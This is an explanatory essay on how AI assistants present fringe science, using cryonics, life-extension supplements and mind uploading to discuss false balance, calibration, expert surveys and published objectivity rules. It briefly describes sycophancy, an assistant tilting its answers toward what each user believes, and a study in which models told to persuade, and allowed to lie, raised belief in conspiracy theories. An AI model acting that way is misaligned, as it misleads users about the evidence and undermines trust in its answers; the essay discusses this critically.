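# How AI assistants should present fringe science backed by enthusiastic communities

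## Fringe science, its supporters and two ways to answer badly

A fringe claim is a scientific claim that most relevant experts reject, doubt or have not examined. It is not necessarily false. Some fringe claims have committed, well-read supporters, and people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about these claims. For example, someone might ask, "Should I sign up for cryonics?" Cryonics is storing a dead person's body or head in liquid nitrogen, at nearly 200 degrees Celsius below zero, in the hope that future medicine can revive the person.

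An assistant might answer a question about cryonics badly in two ways. It might say that cryonics is a scam for rich people who fear death, and that frozen tissue is simply dead. Or it might say that scientists are divided, that supporters point to better preservation methods while critics point out that nobody has been revived, and that the choice is personal.

The scornful reply is dismissive, meaning that it rejects a claim, or the person who raises it, without engaging the arguments or with more confidence than the evidence allows. Supporters of cryonics accept that the cells have stopped working. They argue that memory and personality lie in the brain's physical structure, and that this structure can outlast the activity it once supported. "Frozen tissue is dead" does not address that argument. Many doctors would also put the matter less strongly. *Physician estimates of the feasibility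 of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) surveyed 334 US physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough neural information for a later revival. Of these physicians, 47.0% thought it implausible that preservation would enable revival, and 27.9% thought it plausible. These figures need some caution because few physicians study freezing or memory, and Andrew McKenzie, who co-wrote the survey, has signed an open letter in support of cryonics. Still, the physicians expressed doubt, and saying flatly that cryonics cannot work goes further than that.

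The even-handed reply sounds better and is mostly true, but it creates false balance by giving two positions equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. The Society for Cryobiology, the professional body of researchers who study living things at low temperatures, stated in 2018 that the knowledge needed to revive a whole mammal after cryopreservation does not exist. It called storing bodies for later revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science". (Cryonics Archive's *Cold War*, a history by a cryonics supporter, reprints the statement.) On the other side, the 78 signatories of Biostasis' *Scientists’ Open Letter on Cryonics* see a "credible possibility" that the best current methods keep enough information to restore a person to health. A few are cryobiologists or neuroscientists, but many more come from physics, computing, engineering or philosophy.

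Saying "scientists are divided" also obscures what they disagree about. They disagree about whether the brain's structure survives preservation, but there is almost no evidence about whether anyone will ever repair and restart it. Each question is a sub-claim, a part of a larger claim that can be answered separately, and the physicians' 25.5% applies only to the one about preservation. A user who mistakes it for the odds of waking up may spend tens of thousands of dollars as a result. Mullock and Romanis, in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, call reanimation "a remote possibility" but observe that more people are choosing cryonics. Scorn could also do harm if the supporters turn out to be right, because people who are put off cryonics would be buried or cremated instead.

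### Cryonics, supplements and uploading

Cryonics goes back to Robert Ettinger, whose 1964 book proposed freezing the dead until medicine could mend them. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, a sympathetic essay, quotes his expectation that "huge surgeon-machines" would restore frozen brains cell by cell, and concedes that he was too optimistic. Today the promoters of cryonics include storage organisations such as Alcor, in Arizona, and Tomorrow Bio, in Berlin. According to Fortune (2024), Tomorrow Bio had about 700 paying members and had preserved four people by the end of 2023. Its founder, Emil Kendziorra, described the typical customer as a healthy person of 30 to 40 who works in technology. The company's website calls signing up "a rational decision" and, on the same page, offers half-price membership for life. Kendziorra also signed the scientists' letter. Advocates are people who support a fringe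 claim and write about it in volume, whether from conviction or because they sell something. Kendziorra may well have both motives. The leading doubters are cryobiologists, who know how much damage deep cooling and the protective chemicals do.

Life-extension supplements are pills and powders that sellers market as slowing ageing. NMN is among the best known. The body turns it into NAD+, a molecule that cells need for energy use and DNA repair. NAD+ levels tend to decline with age, and sellers suggest that raising them keeps people younger. Self-experimenters such as Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur who publishes his own regimen, also promote such products. Self-experimenters sometimes change their minds. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley's longevity biohackers are engaged in a dangerous experiment* that the podcasters Tim Ferriss and Kevin Rose warned listeners in March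 about a compound in some ketone supplements, after animal data hinted at liver damage.

Researchers are cautious about NMN, and Ahmed Elbediwy and Nadine Wehida of Kingston University explain why in ScienceAlert. Older mice given compounds of this kind have improved on several measures, but trials in people show a rise in NAD+, mainly in the blood, and no clear improvement in strength, cognition or frailty. Sherman (2026), in *Catching up with healthspan and lifespan supplements*, describes the industry moving from "live longer" language to more careful claims about biological mechanisms. Assistants probably encounter this subject far more often than the other two. More than 60% of US adults take at least one dietary supplement, according to Houston Methodist's *Do Anti-Aging Supplements Work?* (2026), though that figure includes multivitamins.

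Mind uploading is the idea that a computer could one day run a person's mind. It would rely on whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour. Much of the enthusiasm comes from the technology industry. Fortune (2018) quoted Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, as assuming that his brain would end up in the cloud. It also cited the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who had called reanimation or simulation "an abjectly false hope". Other neuroscientists are less sure than Hendricks. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, from MIT's McGovern Institute for brain research, collects the views of six researchers there. Ila Fiete thinks a transfer of consciousness could be possible, Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone would do it, and Caitlin Lienkaemper doubts that the result would be a life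 worth having. In *What are memories made of?*, a 2025 survey, neuroscientists gave even odds that a human emulation will be possible by 2125.

The same people turn up in all three circles. Aubrey de Grey, known for treating ageing as an engineering problem, signed the cryonics letter, and The Skeptic's *The immortality cult, cryonics, and the Arizona way of death* (2026) covers freezing, uploading and life extension as parts of one movement. That grouping is reasonable as social history, but an assistant that carries it over into its answers will go wrong, because each of the three claims would have to be settled in a different way.

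Supplements can be tested now. A researcher can give NMN to some people and a placebo to others and measure what happens. Ageing is slow and most trials last weeks or months, so they produce weaker evidence than one would like. Johnson also recommends taurine, an ingredient of energy drinks. It became fashionable after a 2023 study, but two years later *New research challenges belief that taurine supplements support longevity* (Greenfield, 2025) reported evidence against it.

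Cryonics can be tested only in part. Scientists can examine how well a preserved brain keeps its structure, but they cannot test today whether doctors a century from now will be able to repair it. Any answer therefore has to include a forecast about technology that does not exist.

Assessing uploading also requires a forecast, along with answers about survival and consciousness that experiments may never supply. Suppose engineers built an emulation that talked, remembered and joked exactly as a particular woman did. Her family could still disagree about whether she had survived or had died and been copied, and about whether the emulation felt anything. A better brain scan would not obviously help them settle either question.

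### Claims that are refuted, conspiratorial or merely unpopular

A refuted claim is one that evidence has shown to be false, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. Satellites, time zones and long-haul flights all contradict it, and an assistant can tell the user so without hedging. Cryonics has not been disproved in this way. No one has been revived after cryonic preservation, which is a good reason for doubt but leaves the question open.

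A conspiracy theory holds that a group of people secretly brought something about and is hiding it. Believers tend to count missing evidence in its favour, as a sign that the plotters hid their work well. Fringe communities do complain of persecution, sometimes accurately. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology adopted a by-law, which Cryonics Archive quotes, denying membership to anyone who engaged in or promoted freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation". A user who brings this up is describing a documented act of a professional body, so an assistant should not treat the remark as conspiracy thinking. However, the by-law is not evidence that cryonics works.

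Other views are held by a minority within an active field, who publish in the same journals as their opponents and argue over the same data. Most of the neuroscientists who answered *What are memories made of?* agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, and much less in molecular detail. Colleagues who put more weight on molecules are in the minority but not fringe, and their opponents have read their work. Many fringe claims have never been scrutinized that way, so an expert's silence about one of them is weak evidence either way.

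These labels apply to individual claims, and they can change. It is ordinary science that NMN raises NAD+ in the blood, but the claim that it makes people live longer is currently fringe. A long enough trial could change that label to accepted or refuted.

### Where an assistant's answer comes from

An AI assistant's answer on cryonics starts with pretraining, the first stage of building the language model behind it. The model learns to predict very large amounts of text, a fragment at a time, and so absorbs much of what people have written about freezing, brains and death. What it learns depends on how often people have made a claim as well as on how good their reasons were. The text includes question-and-answer forums and social media, according to BMJ Group's April 2026 account of an audit that checked five chatbots for false balance and other faults. The scientific part typically comes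 from articles that are free to read, which make up only 30–50% of published studies.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant that behaves in particular ways. Developers give the model examples of good answers and reward answers that human raters or other models rate highly, sometimes using rules of conduct that the developer has published. Most of the model's information about vitrified brains comes from pretraining, but post-training has more influence on whether it lectures the user, hedges, or recommends a provider.

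Many assistants use retrieval, fetching documents, usually from the web, for the model to read while it answers. A search on cryonics might return the cryobiologists' statement, Tomorrow Bio's sales page, or both. A text from a well-known outlet may not be disinterested. Fortune, which ran the news report on taurine, also carries Snyder's *The Best NMN Supplements of 2026* (2025), a shopping guide by a commerce writer that promises "Anti-Aging Support Approved by Experts". Retrieval is least reliable in a data void, a subject with so few authoritative pages that searches return mostly advocates' pages. Cryonics may be one, since cryobiologists who regard it as outside their science have little reason to write about it.

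### Calibration and sycophancy

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence in claims matches how often they turn out to be true. Suppose it gives each of 100 supplement claims a 10% chance. If later trials confirm about ten of them, the assistant was well calibrated. If they confirm 30, its 10% estimate was too dismissive, and if they confirm only one, it was too generous.

A good calibration score is not enough. If 10 of 100 claims hold up, an assistant could earn one by giving every claim a 10% chance. A more discerning assistant might give 20 of the claims a 40% chance and see eight hold up, and give the other 80 a 2.5% chance and see two hold up. It would be just as well calibrated and much more useful to someone deciding what to buy in a pharmacy. Calibration can't be measured for claims about reviving frozen people, because there are no outcomes to count. Trust in an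 assistant's estimate there has to depend on the reasons it gives and on its record with claims that evidence has already settled.

Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. Suppose an assistant tells a user who mentions ten years of Alcor membership that revival is quite plausible, then tells another, who writes that her brother has joined a freezing cult, that it is hopeless. At least one of these answers is wrong. The assistant can reasonably adapt its tone and explanation to each user, but it should give both the same probability unless one of them has supplied new evidence.

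Journalists make all of these mistakes too, but an article on cryonics reaches only one outlet's readers, carries a byline, and can be rebutted in a rival publication. A few assistants answer the same question for very many people, who often use them like a search engine, as BMJ Group points out. Each user sees one fluent answer with no competing account beside it. In the audit, which tested chatbots in February 2025, those answers were consistently confident and had few caveats. If an assistant leans towards scorn or promotion, it repeats that bias across many private conversations, where neither cryobiologists nor cryonicists can read it and object. A sycophantic assistant also adapts its answer to each user's opinions, whereas a newspaper prints the same article for all its readers.

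## What standard a fair answer should meet

Judging whether an assistant leans towards scorn or promotion requires some idea of what a fair answer would contain. There are four plausible standards: an assistant can report what most experts think, weigh the evidence itself, describe the competing positions without a verdict, or give its own estimate with reasons. The choice of standard can change the answer about a fringe claim a good deal, though it hardly matters when someone asks whether the Earth is flat.

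### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "If I die next year and a cryonics company preserves me well, will anyone ever be able to revive me?"

An assistant that reports expert consensus might reply: "Most experts doubt it. The Society for Cryobiology has described storing bodies for later revival as speculation or hope. In a 2026 survey, more US physicians thought revival implausible than plausible."

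An assistant that weighs the evidence might reply: "Nobody has revived a person, or any whole mammal, after storage in liquid nitrogen. Scientists can examine how much of a brain's structure survives the process, which bears on whether your memories would still be there. No experiment shows that anyone could repair the damage and restart the brain."

A reply that describes the positions without a verdict might read: "Supporters argue that memory and personality lie in the brain's structure, that good preservation can keep this structure, and that future medicine may repair the rest. Critics answer that deep cooling and the protective chemicals do serious damage that nobody knows how to reverse."

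And if it gives its own estimate: "Probably not. I would put the chance at about 2%. Enough of your brain has to survive, the company has to keep you cold for a very long time, and someone has to learn how to repair you and then decide to do it. I am least sure about the repair, so my figure could be several times too high or too low." (The 2% is invented, to show the form of such an answer.)

None of these replies is false, but they would leave the user with different impressions. Someone who read only the two positions might guess that the odds are about even, while someone who read only the consensus might think that specialists had studied revival closely and ruled it out.

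### The case for each standard and the main objection

The best argument for reporting consensus is that users can rarely judge the evidence themselves. Specialists have spent years learning which results to trust, and anyone can check whether an assistant has quoted a survey or a professional body correctly. The main objection is that a consensus is only as good as the work behind it. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on false balance in science reporting, points out that scientific consensus comes from the strength of the evidence, and that a student's experiment can disprove even a Nobel laureate's hypothesis. If so, expert opinion is a proxy for the evidence, and it is no use on a claim the experts have not examined.

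Weighing the evidence directly avoids the shortcut. The science journalist Boyce Rensberger, quoted in the same essay, said that balanced coverage means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". An assistant that works this way can also take account of a new supplement trial before any professional body has updated its advice. But it needs good judgement. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) report that most answers to a question about detecting gravitational waves were bland. Some contained bizarre suggestions that people who work with the detectors would not make, since they know, for instance, that nobody can turn a large detector to face another way. Newer models may avoid that mistake, but users still have little way to tell whether a fluent answer rests on a sound weighing of the evidence.

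An assistant that describes positions without giving a verdict leaves the decision to the user. This matters when a few companies' assistants talk to a large part of the public, and it is probably the best approach to questions about values. On factual questions, however, the assistant cannot avoid judging, because it has to decide which positions to include and how much space to give each, and users will draw conclusions from those choices. If it gives cryobiologists and cryonics companies a paragraph each, it implies that their claims are about equally well supported.

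An estimate answers the user's question. Other people can compare it with later events or challenge the reasons behind it, which they can't do with a vague summary. But an assistant can be persuasive without being right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had several leading models argue for or against conspiracy theories, with prompts that allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against, and they reported more trust in AI. The researchers had told these models to persuade, not to give a labelled estimate, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs. Even so, users' satisfaction with an estimate is poor evidence of its quality.

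### OpenAI's rule on objectivity

Developers can set different standards for different kinds of question, as OpenAI does in the "Assume an objective point of view" section of its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave. For factual questions, OpenAI wants evidence from reliable sources, with emphasis on the positions that have the strongest scientific support. For most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it wants the assistant to give relevant context and take no stance. On topics with several perspectives, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention among the positions according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support".

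OpenAI also rules out both of the bad cryonics answers described earlier. The assistant should avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. It may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but it should not offer "blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user". A related rule forbids the assistant to pursue its own agenda, which OpenAI says it could do by emphasising points selectively, omitting viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial topic. Neither rule settles whether the assistant should give its own probability when a user asks for a forecast.

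That version dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", which would apply to a question such as "Why does NMN make people live longer?" OpenAI announced no change to the objectivity rule in either. The rule is a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

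The phrase "acceptance and evidential support" contains two measures, and OpenAI does not explain what to do when they differ. They seldom differ for a claim that many experts have tested. Researchers looked hard for a link between vaccines and autism and did not find one, so the claim that one exists has little acceptance and little support. But when few experts have studied a claim, its low acceptance may only reflect a lack of interest.

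Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true. If specialists have tested it properly, they might reject it 95% of the time when it is false and 20% of the time when it is true. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, we multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 0.20/0.95. This gives odds of about 1 to 43, so the specialists' rejection lowers the chance that the claim is true from 10% to about 2%.

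Now suppose that hardly any specialists have examined the claim. Nearly every such claim will lack acceptance, perhaps 99% of the false ones and 97% of the true ones. Learning that this claim lacks acceptance therefore lowers its chance of being true only from 10% to 9.8%. An assistant that reported "experts do not accept this" would be correct in both cases, but most users would take it as a rejection both times. The neglect isn't evidence for the claim either, so it remains unlikely to be true.

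Counting only the specialists who have studied the claim does not fully solve the problem. Some of them may have taken up brain preservation because they already believed in it. Acceptance among them would then be too high for the same reason that acceptance in the wider field is too low.

### Wikipedia's rules on weight

Wikipedia's principle of due weight is that an article should represent significant opinions in proportion to their prominence. Its fringe theories guideline, as copied on the US Civil Air Patrol wiki CAPipedia, applies this principle to ideas that depart significantly from the mainstream of a field. A fringe idea should get little or no room in an article on a mainstream subject, but an article about the idea itself can explain it at length, as long as readers can see what experts think of it. The same distinction works for assistants. A user who asks how memory works does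 not need to hear about cryonics, but one who asks about cryonics should get its supporters' full argument, along with what cryobiologists think of it.

The guideline also treats neglected ideas more carefully than OpenAI's phrase does. If editors can find no reliable source on an idea's standing, they should assume that it has not received "consideration or acceptance". They need a source to call it rejected or to give it a label such as "pseudoscience". They also should not let readers infer that a claim has support because few people have disputed it. If advocates have mostly self-published, editors may cite critics whose work is not peer-reviewed either. Wikipedia calls this parity of sources, and it is useful for a subject like cryonics.

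Wikipedia's approach is a limited model for assistants. Its editors are not allowed to publish their own analysis. They can leave out an idea that independent writers have ignored, but an assistant asked directly about such an idea has to say something.

### What false balance does to readers

Journalists argued about balance long before chatbots existed. Climate coverage gave sceptics equal time despite an overwhelming scientific consensus, and the study usually cited on this is Boykoff and Boykoff (2004). *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, finds the same fault in reporting on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and in September 2025 coverage that treated the US president's warnings about paracetamol and scientists' rebuttals as if they were equally valid.

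Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the obvious remedy, which is to quote both sides and then tell readers where most experts stand. In his second study, 393 people online each saw one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of an expert panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On a carbon tax, for example, 93% of the economists agreed that it would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. In half of the conditions, participants saw only this information. In the other half, they also read one short comment from an economist on each side, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments.

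People who read those two comments saw less agreement on the statements that most of the economists supported, even though the exact figures for the panel were on the same screen. They were also less inclined to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Putting the figures before or after the comments made no detectable difference to how much agreement people saw.

Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. People who saw a full count of the reviews were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones if they also read the best and worst review of each film. The effect was small to moderate, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. It was largest in the experiment where people had to rate each excerpt, and so pay attention to it. Koehler did not test scientific claims, and he notes that people might treat experts differently there.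 Still, an assistant that describes both sides of cryonics at equal length probably can't correct the impression this gives by adding a sentence about what most cryobiologists think.

Giving the better-supported side more voices may not help either. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. In some versions three advocates of vaccination faced three opponents, and in others five faced one. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the opponents reduced the damage to viewers' attitudes, even when all the guests spoke. Explaining false balance before the debate did reduce the damage, whether or not anyone rebutted the opponents' arguments. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* tested a similar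 warning, about the tobacco industry's use of false balance, before a mock news article on climate change. It also concluded that exposing a misleading technique weakens its effect.

Schmid and colleagues caution that their result may hold only for highly educated people such as university students, and none of the experiments' participants were talking to a chatbot. With those reservations, the experiments suggest that when two positions are unequally supported, an assistant should say so before describing them.

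Assistants may be less prone to false balance than journalists were, at least on well-documented subjects. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with sceptical questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and the models did not shift towards false balance. This is only mildly reassuring about cryonics and uploading, which lack the explicit consensus that a model can learn and repeat on those three subjects.

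### Does reporting consensus entrench error?

Advocates of fringe claims often reply that experts have been wrong before. If assistants had existed a century ago and reported only the consensus, they would have told millions of people that continents do not move. Students would have had less reason to study the question, and the error might have lasted longer.

Some fringe ideas do become mainstream. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists did not accept it until the 1960s. According to CAPipedia's fringe theories guideline, critics objected that no known mechanism could move continents and that the proposed ones were implausible. They had a point about the mechanisms, and opinion changed when plate tectonics supplied a better one. The guideline also lists the existence of Troy, the Norse colonisation of the Americas and the Big Bang as ideas that became mainstream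 once evidence for them appeared.

If an AI assistant had existed in 1930, it could have truthfully said, "Most geologists reject continental drift, mainly because nobody knows of a force that could move a continent." A curious student would have learned from that answer which discovery could change the experts' minds. The answer "Continents do not move" would have been false. Much of the harm that advocates fear comes from presenting experts' opinion as settled fact and leaving out their reasons.

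Many fringe claims, however, have not held up. Inventors have promoted perpetual motion machines for centuries, and none has worked. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reliably reproduce it. Homeopaths still maintain that water remembers substances once dissolved in it. Giving a hearing to the claim that vaccines cause autism also misled people about expert opinion. Koehler reviews experiments by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues in which readers of "balanced" articles saw more disagreement and less certainty among experts than readers of articles that gave only the dominant view.

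Nobody can turn these examples into a success rate, because vindicated ideas end up in textbooks while most failed ones are forgotten. A list of famous cases therefore makes fringe claims look better than they are. "They laughed at Wegener" is a reason to keep some doubt about a consensus, but it is almost no evidence for cryonics in particular. Supporters of the vindicated ideas won by producing a mechanism or a body of evidence that their opponents could examine. An assistant can more usefully ask whether the supporters of a current claim have done the same.

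The worry about entrenchment is strongest when experts have barely examined a claim. If an assistant tells every student that scientists reject it, few students will study it, and people will keep mistaking the lack of research for rejection by experts. Social pressure can have the same effect. The Society for Cryobiology's 1982 by-law against people who promoted freezing the dead gave members a reason, apart from the evidence, to keep any sympathy to themselves. In such cases, "few experts have studied this" is more accurate than "experts reject this" and less likely to discourage the research that would settle the matter.

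### Which standard to use

Each of the four standards suits some kinds of question. A fringe claim usually raises several kinds, so an assistant should choose a standard for each sub-claim.

| The sub-claim | What the assistant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have studied it and largely agree | Report their view and their main reason | Whether NMN raises NAD+ in the blood |
| Evidence exists, but few experts have studied it | Say that few have, then weigh the evidence | How much of a brain's structure cryonic preservation keeps |
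| It depends on future technology | Give an estimate, label it as the assistant's own, and explain it | Whether anyone will learn to repair a preserved brain |
| It depends on values or on a philosophical dispute | Describe the main positions without a verdict | Whether an emulation of a woman would be that woman |

If the user wants one overall answer, the assistant should start with the sub-claim that most limits the overall claim. For cryonics that is probably repair, so the assistant should say early on that nobody knows how to do it, regardless of the evidence on preservation.

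This rule has drawbacks. It makes answers longer, and many users want a single line. It also requires the assistant to sort the sub-claims correctly. Advocates have an interest in describing a rejected claim as unexamined, and an assistant that believes them will present questions that experts have settled as open. The estimates also give one company's model some influence over what many people expect of the future. A developer who is uncomfortable with that could have the assistant report the range of published forecasts instead, although few exist for the repair of preserved brains.

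The rule also makes an assistant slow to recognise when an expert consensus is wrong. An assistant following it would have spent decades reporting that geologists rejected continental drift, and why, until the geologists changed their minds.

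## Finding out what the relevant experts think

Before an assistant can say that experts reject a claim, or that few have studied it, it has to find out which is true. It can do this in six steps:

1. List the fields that the claim touches.
2. Ask which of those fields has tested it.
3. Look for surveys of people in those fields and position statements by their professional bodies.
4. Check who ran each survey and who paid for it.
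5. Read the exact question that respondents answered.
6. Report the spread of answers as well as the middle.

For a supplement like NMN, the first two steps are quick, because researchers who run clinical trials have tested it in people. Cryonics involves many more fields. Cryobiologists know what deep cooling does to tissue, neuroscientists study what must be preserved in a brain for memories to survive, and intensive-care doctors know what happens to a brain in the minutes after the heart stops. Researchers in each field have tested part of the claim, but nobody has tested reviving a person. Uploading also involves computing and philosophy, and there is a survey of philosophers.

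Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. Knowing more than most people is not enough. By that definition, there may be no experts on repairing preserved brains, only experts in neighbouring fields who can make better-informed guesses than a layperson. An assistant should name the experts' field, as in "cryobiologists doubt this", so that users can judge how close it is to the question.

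The Society for Cryobiology's position statement gives the society's official view, but not how many members share it or how sure they are. A survey can supply those numbers, though only for the people who chose to answer. If an assistant finds neither a position statement nor a survey, it should say that it found no measure of expert opinion, and not guess.

### When experts disagree

Goldman is mainly concerned with a layperson who cannot judge a subject directly and hears two apparent experts contradict each other about it. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree, appraisals of the two experts' expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

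Listeners who cannot follow the technical details can still use a debate to judge which expert knows more. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more, although he warns that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are. This test works poorly for cryonics because its supporters have written replies to the common objections, and if cryobiologists do not answer, the supporters can appear to have won even though no debate took place.

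Counting the experts on each side has a similar problem. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand of them add nothing to his credibility. The 78 scientists who signed the open letter on cryonics are not a cult, but their signatures count for less if many of them were persuaded by the same few writers. The opinion of a cryobiologist who repeats the society's position without having looked at the evidence also counts for less.

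Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that people do use tests like Goldman's, often sensibly, but that using them to settle a real dispute takes expertise that laypeople lack. Scientists rely on one another all the time, and how much reliance is healthy varies from field to field, so an outsider cannot easily check a climate contrarian's claim that the consensus is groupthink. Levy concludes that people can use the tests only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which is little help to someone who began by trusting the wrong people.

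An assistant can follow a technical paper better than Goldman's layperson can, but Levy's objection still applies to it, because the sources it trusts depend on its training. The objection is strongest against using the five tests to decide which side to believe, and much weaker against using them to describe the evidence. For example, an assistant can notice that a survey's co-author runs a cryonics company, and tell the user so, without expertise in cryobiology.

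### What 312 neuroscientists said about memory

*What are memories made of?* reports a survey that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie ran between August and October 2024. They emailed one group made up mainly of researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 people replied from 273 working addresses (12.1%). They also emailed people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied from 3,830 working addresses (7.3%). Only 230 of the 312 respondents finished the survey.

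The invitation offered $75 to the engram researchers and $20 to the others, and it described the subject only as the neuroscience of memory. This is a strength of the design, because it gave enthusiasts for brain preservation no special reason to reply. But more than nine in ten of those contacted did not answer, and their views are unknown. People who model brains on computers may also be more open to emulation than other neuroscientists are.

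For the main question, respondents imagined a laboratory animal's brain that had been successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a method that fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it, and assumed that the brain could be stored indefinitely. They then gave the probability that it would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median was 41%. The researchers deliberately left out practical failures because they wanted to know where neuroscientists think memories are stored. That is reasonable for a study of memory, but it means the figure does not describe a cryonics customer's prospects.

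The median can also mislead, because answers clustered around 10% and 75%. A user who hears that neuroscientists "put it at about 40%" will think most of them are mildly doubtful, when some thought it unlikely and others thought it likely. The median was 30% among the engram researchers and 50% among the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be due to chance. Answers did not detectably vary with how respondents rated their own expertise in memory.

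Respondents also guessed what other neuroscientists would say, and their guesses correlated strongly with their own answers (0.76). This is a good reason not to rely on one neuroscientist's account of what the field thinks, for example in a magazine interview.

Two further questions were about whole brain emulation. The median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could in theory use a preserved brain and activity recordings from other members of the species to build an emulation with the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median rose to 62% if researchers also had detailed recordings of the animal's own brain cells. Cryonics customers do not have such recordings, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

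The researchers also wanted to know when an emulation of at least one worm, one mouse and one human would exist. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are less precise than they look. Respondents chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so "2125" covers several decades. An assistant that gives only the middle date also leaves out a range of 125 years.

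### What 334 doctors said about revival

The same three researchers wrote *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. They recruited US doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform that checks doctors' registration, and paid them $28 or $43 each. They sought 150 primary care doctors and about 180 specialists, with limits for each specialty. Of 598 doctors who responded to the invitation, 208 could not continue because their specialty had reached its limit. The researchers excluded another 41 for trying to submit their answers in under three minutes.

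This survey's response rate is unknown because the researchers do not report how many doctors saw the invitation. Its title, "Understanding your thoughts on preservation procedures post declaration of death", also revealed the subject, so doctors who found the idea intriguing may have been more likely to click than those who found it absurd.

The doctors read about an elderly patient who wanted preservation and received it within minutes of a cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies then showed that the brain's structure was intact down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, including the positions of key molecules. The doctors estimated the chance that much of the information behind memory and personality was still there, so that technology might one day revive the patient. Their median estimate was 25.5%.

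The scenario assumes that the brain's structure survived, which is much of what critics of cryonics dispute. An estimate for a real customer has to include the chance of being preserved that well. If, to invent a figure, one customer in five were preserved that well and the rest had no chance of revival, the doctors' 25.5% would become about 5%. The wording also combines two questions, whether the information survives and whether anyone could use it to revive the patient, so doctors who gave the same number may have had different doubts.

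Doctors who were more familiar with preservation tended to give higher estimates, though the correlation was weak, at 0.26. The researchers suggest that learning about preservation may make doctors more confident in it, or that doctors who already like the idea of life extension may read more about preservation. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. In a press statement that appears in Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*, Zeleznikow-Johnston leaned towards the first, suggesting that much of the hesitancy "may come from simple unfamiliarity" with the science.

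Gizmodo also reported a median of 72% among neurosurgeons. The published paper gives medians of roughly 20% to 30% across the specialties, so an assistant that finds the 72% figure in a search should leave it out.

### Researchers with a stake in the answer

All three researchers have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Bio and owns shares in it. McKenzie works for a non-profit in Oregon that preserves brains. Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation and has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. The preprint of *What are memories made of?* discloses that CryoDAO, a Swiss research association, funded the work and that Kendziorra sat on its board.

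These interests are a reason to read the surveys closely, but not to dismiss them. The researchers published their questions and the raw answers, and reported that more doctors found revival implausible than plausible. Zeleznikow-Johnston writes in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, his summary of the second survey, that he wants preservation to work and was hoping for results like these. He also asks sceptics to repeat the study.

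A researcher's hopes are more likely to affect a survey's design than its arithmetic. Both of the main questions assumed that preservation had gone very well. The invitation to doctors referred to "preservation procedures" and didn't mention "cryonics". *Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that mainstream researchers may find the newer description more agreeable.

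A survey's background text can be even more one-sided. In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, respondents first read that cryonics was "an experimental practice of emergency medicine" and that its oldest provider was a non-profit that had operated continuously for 53 years. The text did not mention that nobody has been revived. An assistant that reports such a survey's results should describe what respondents read before answering.

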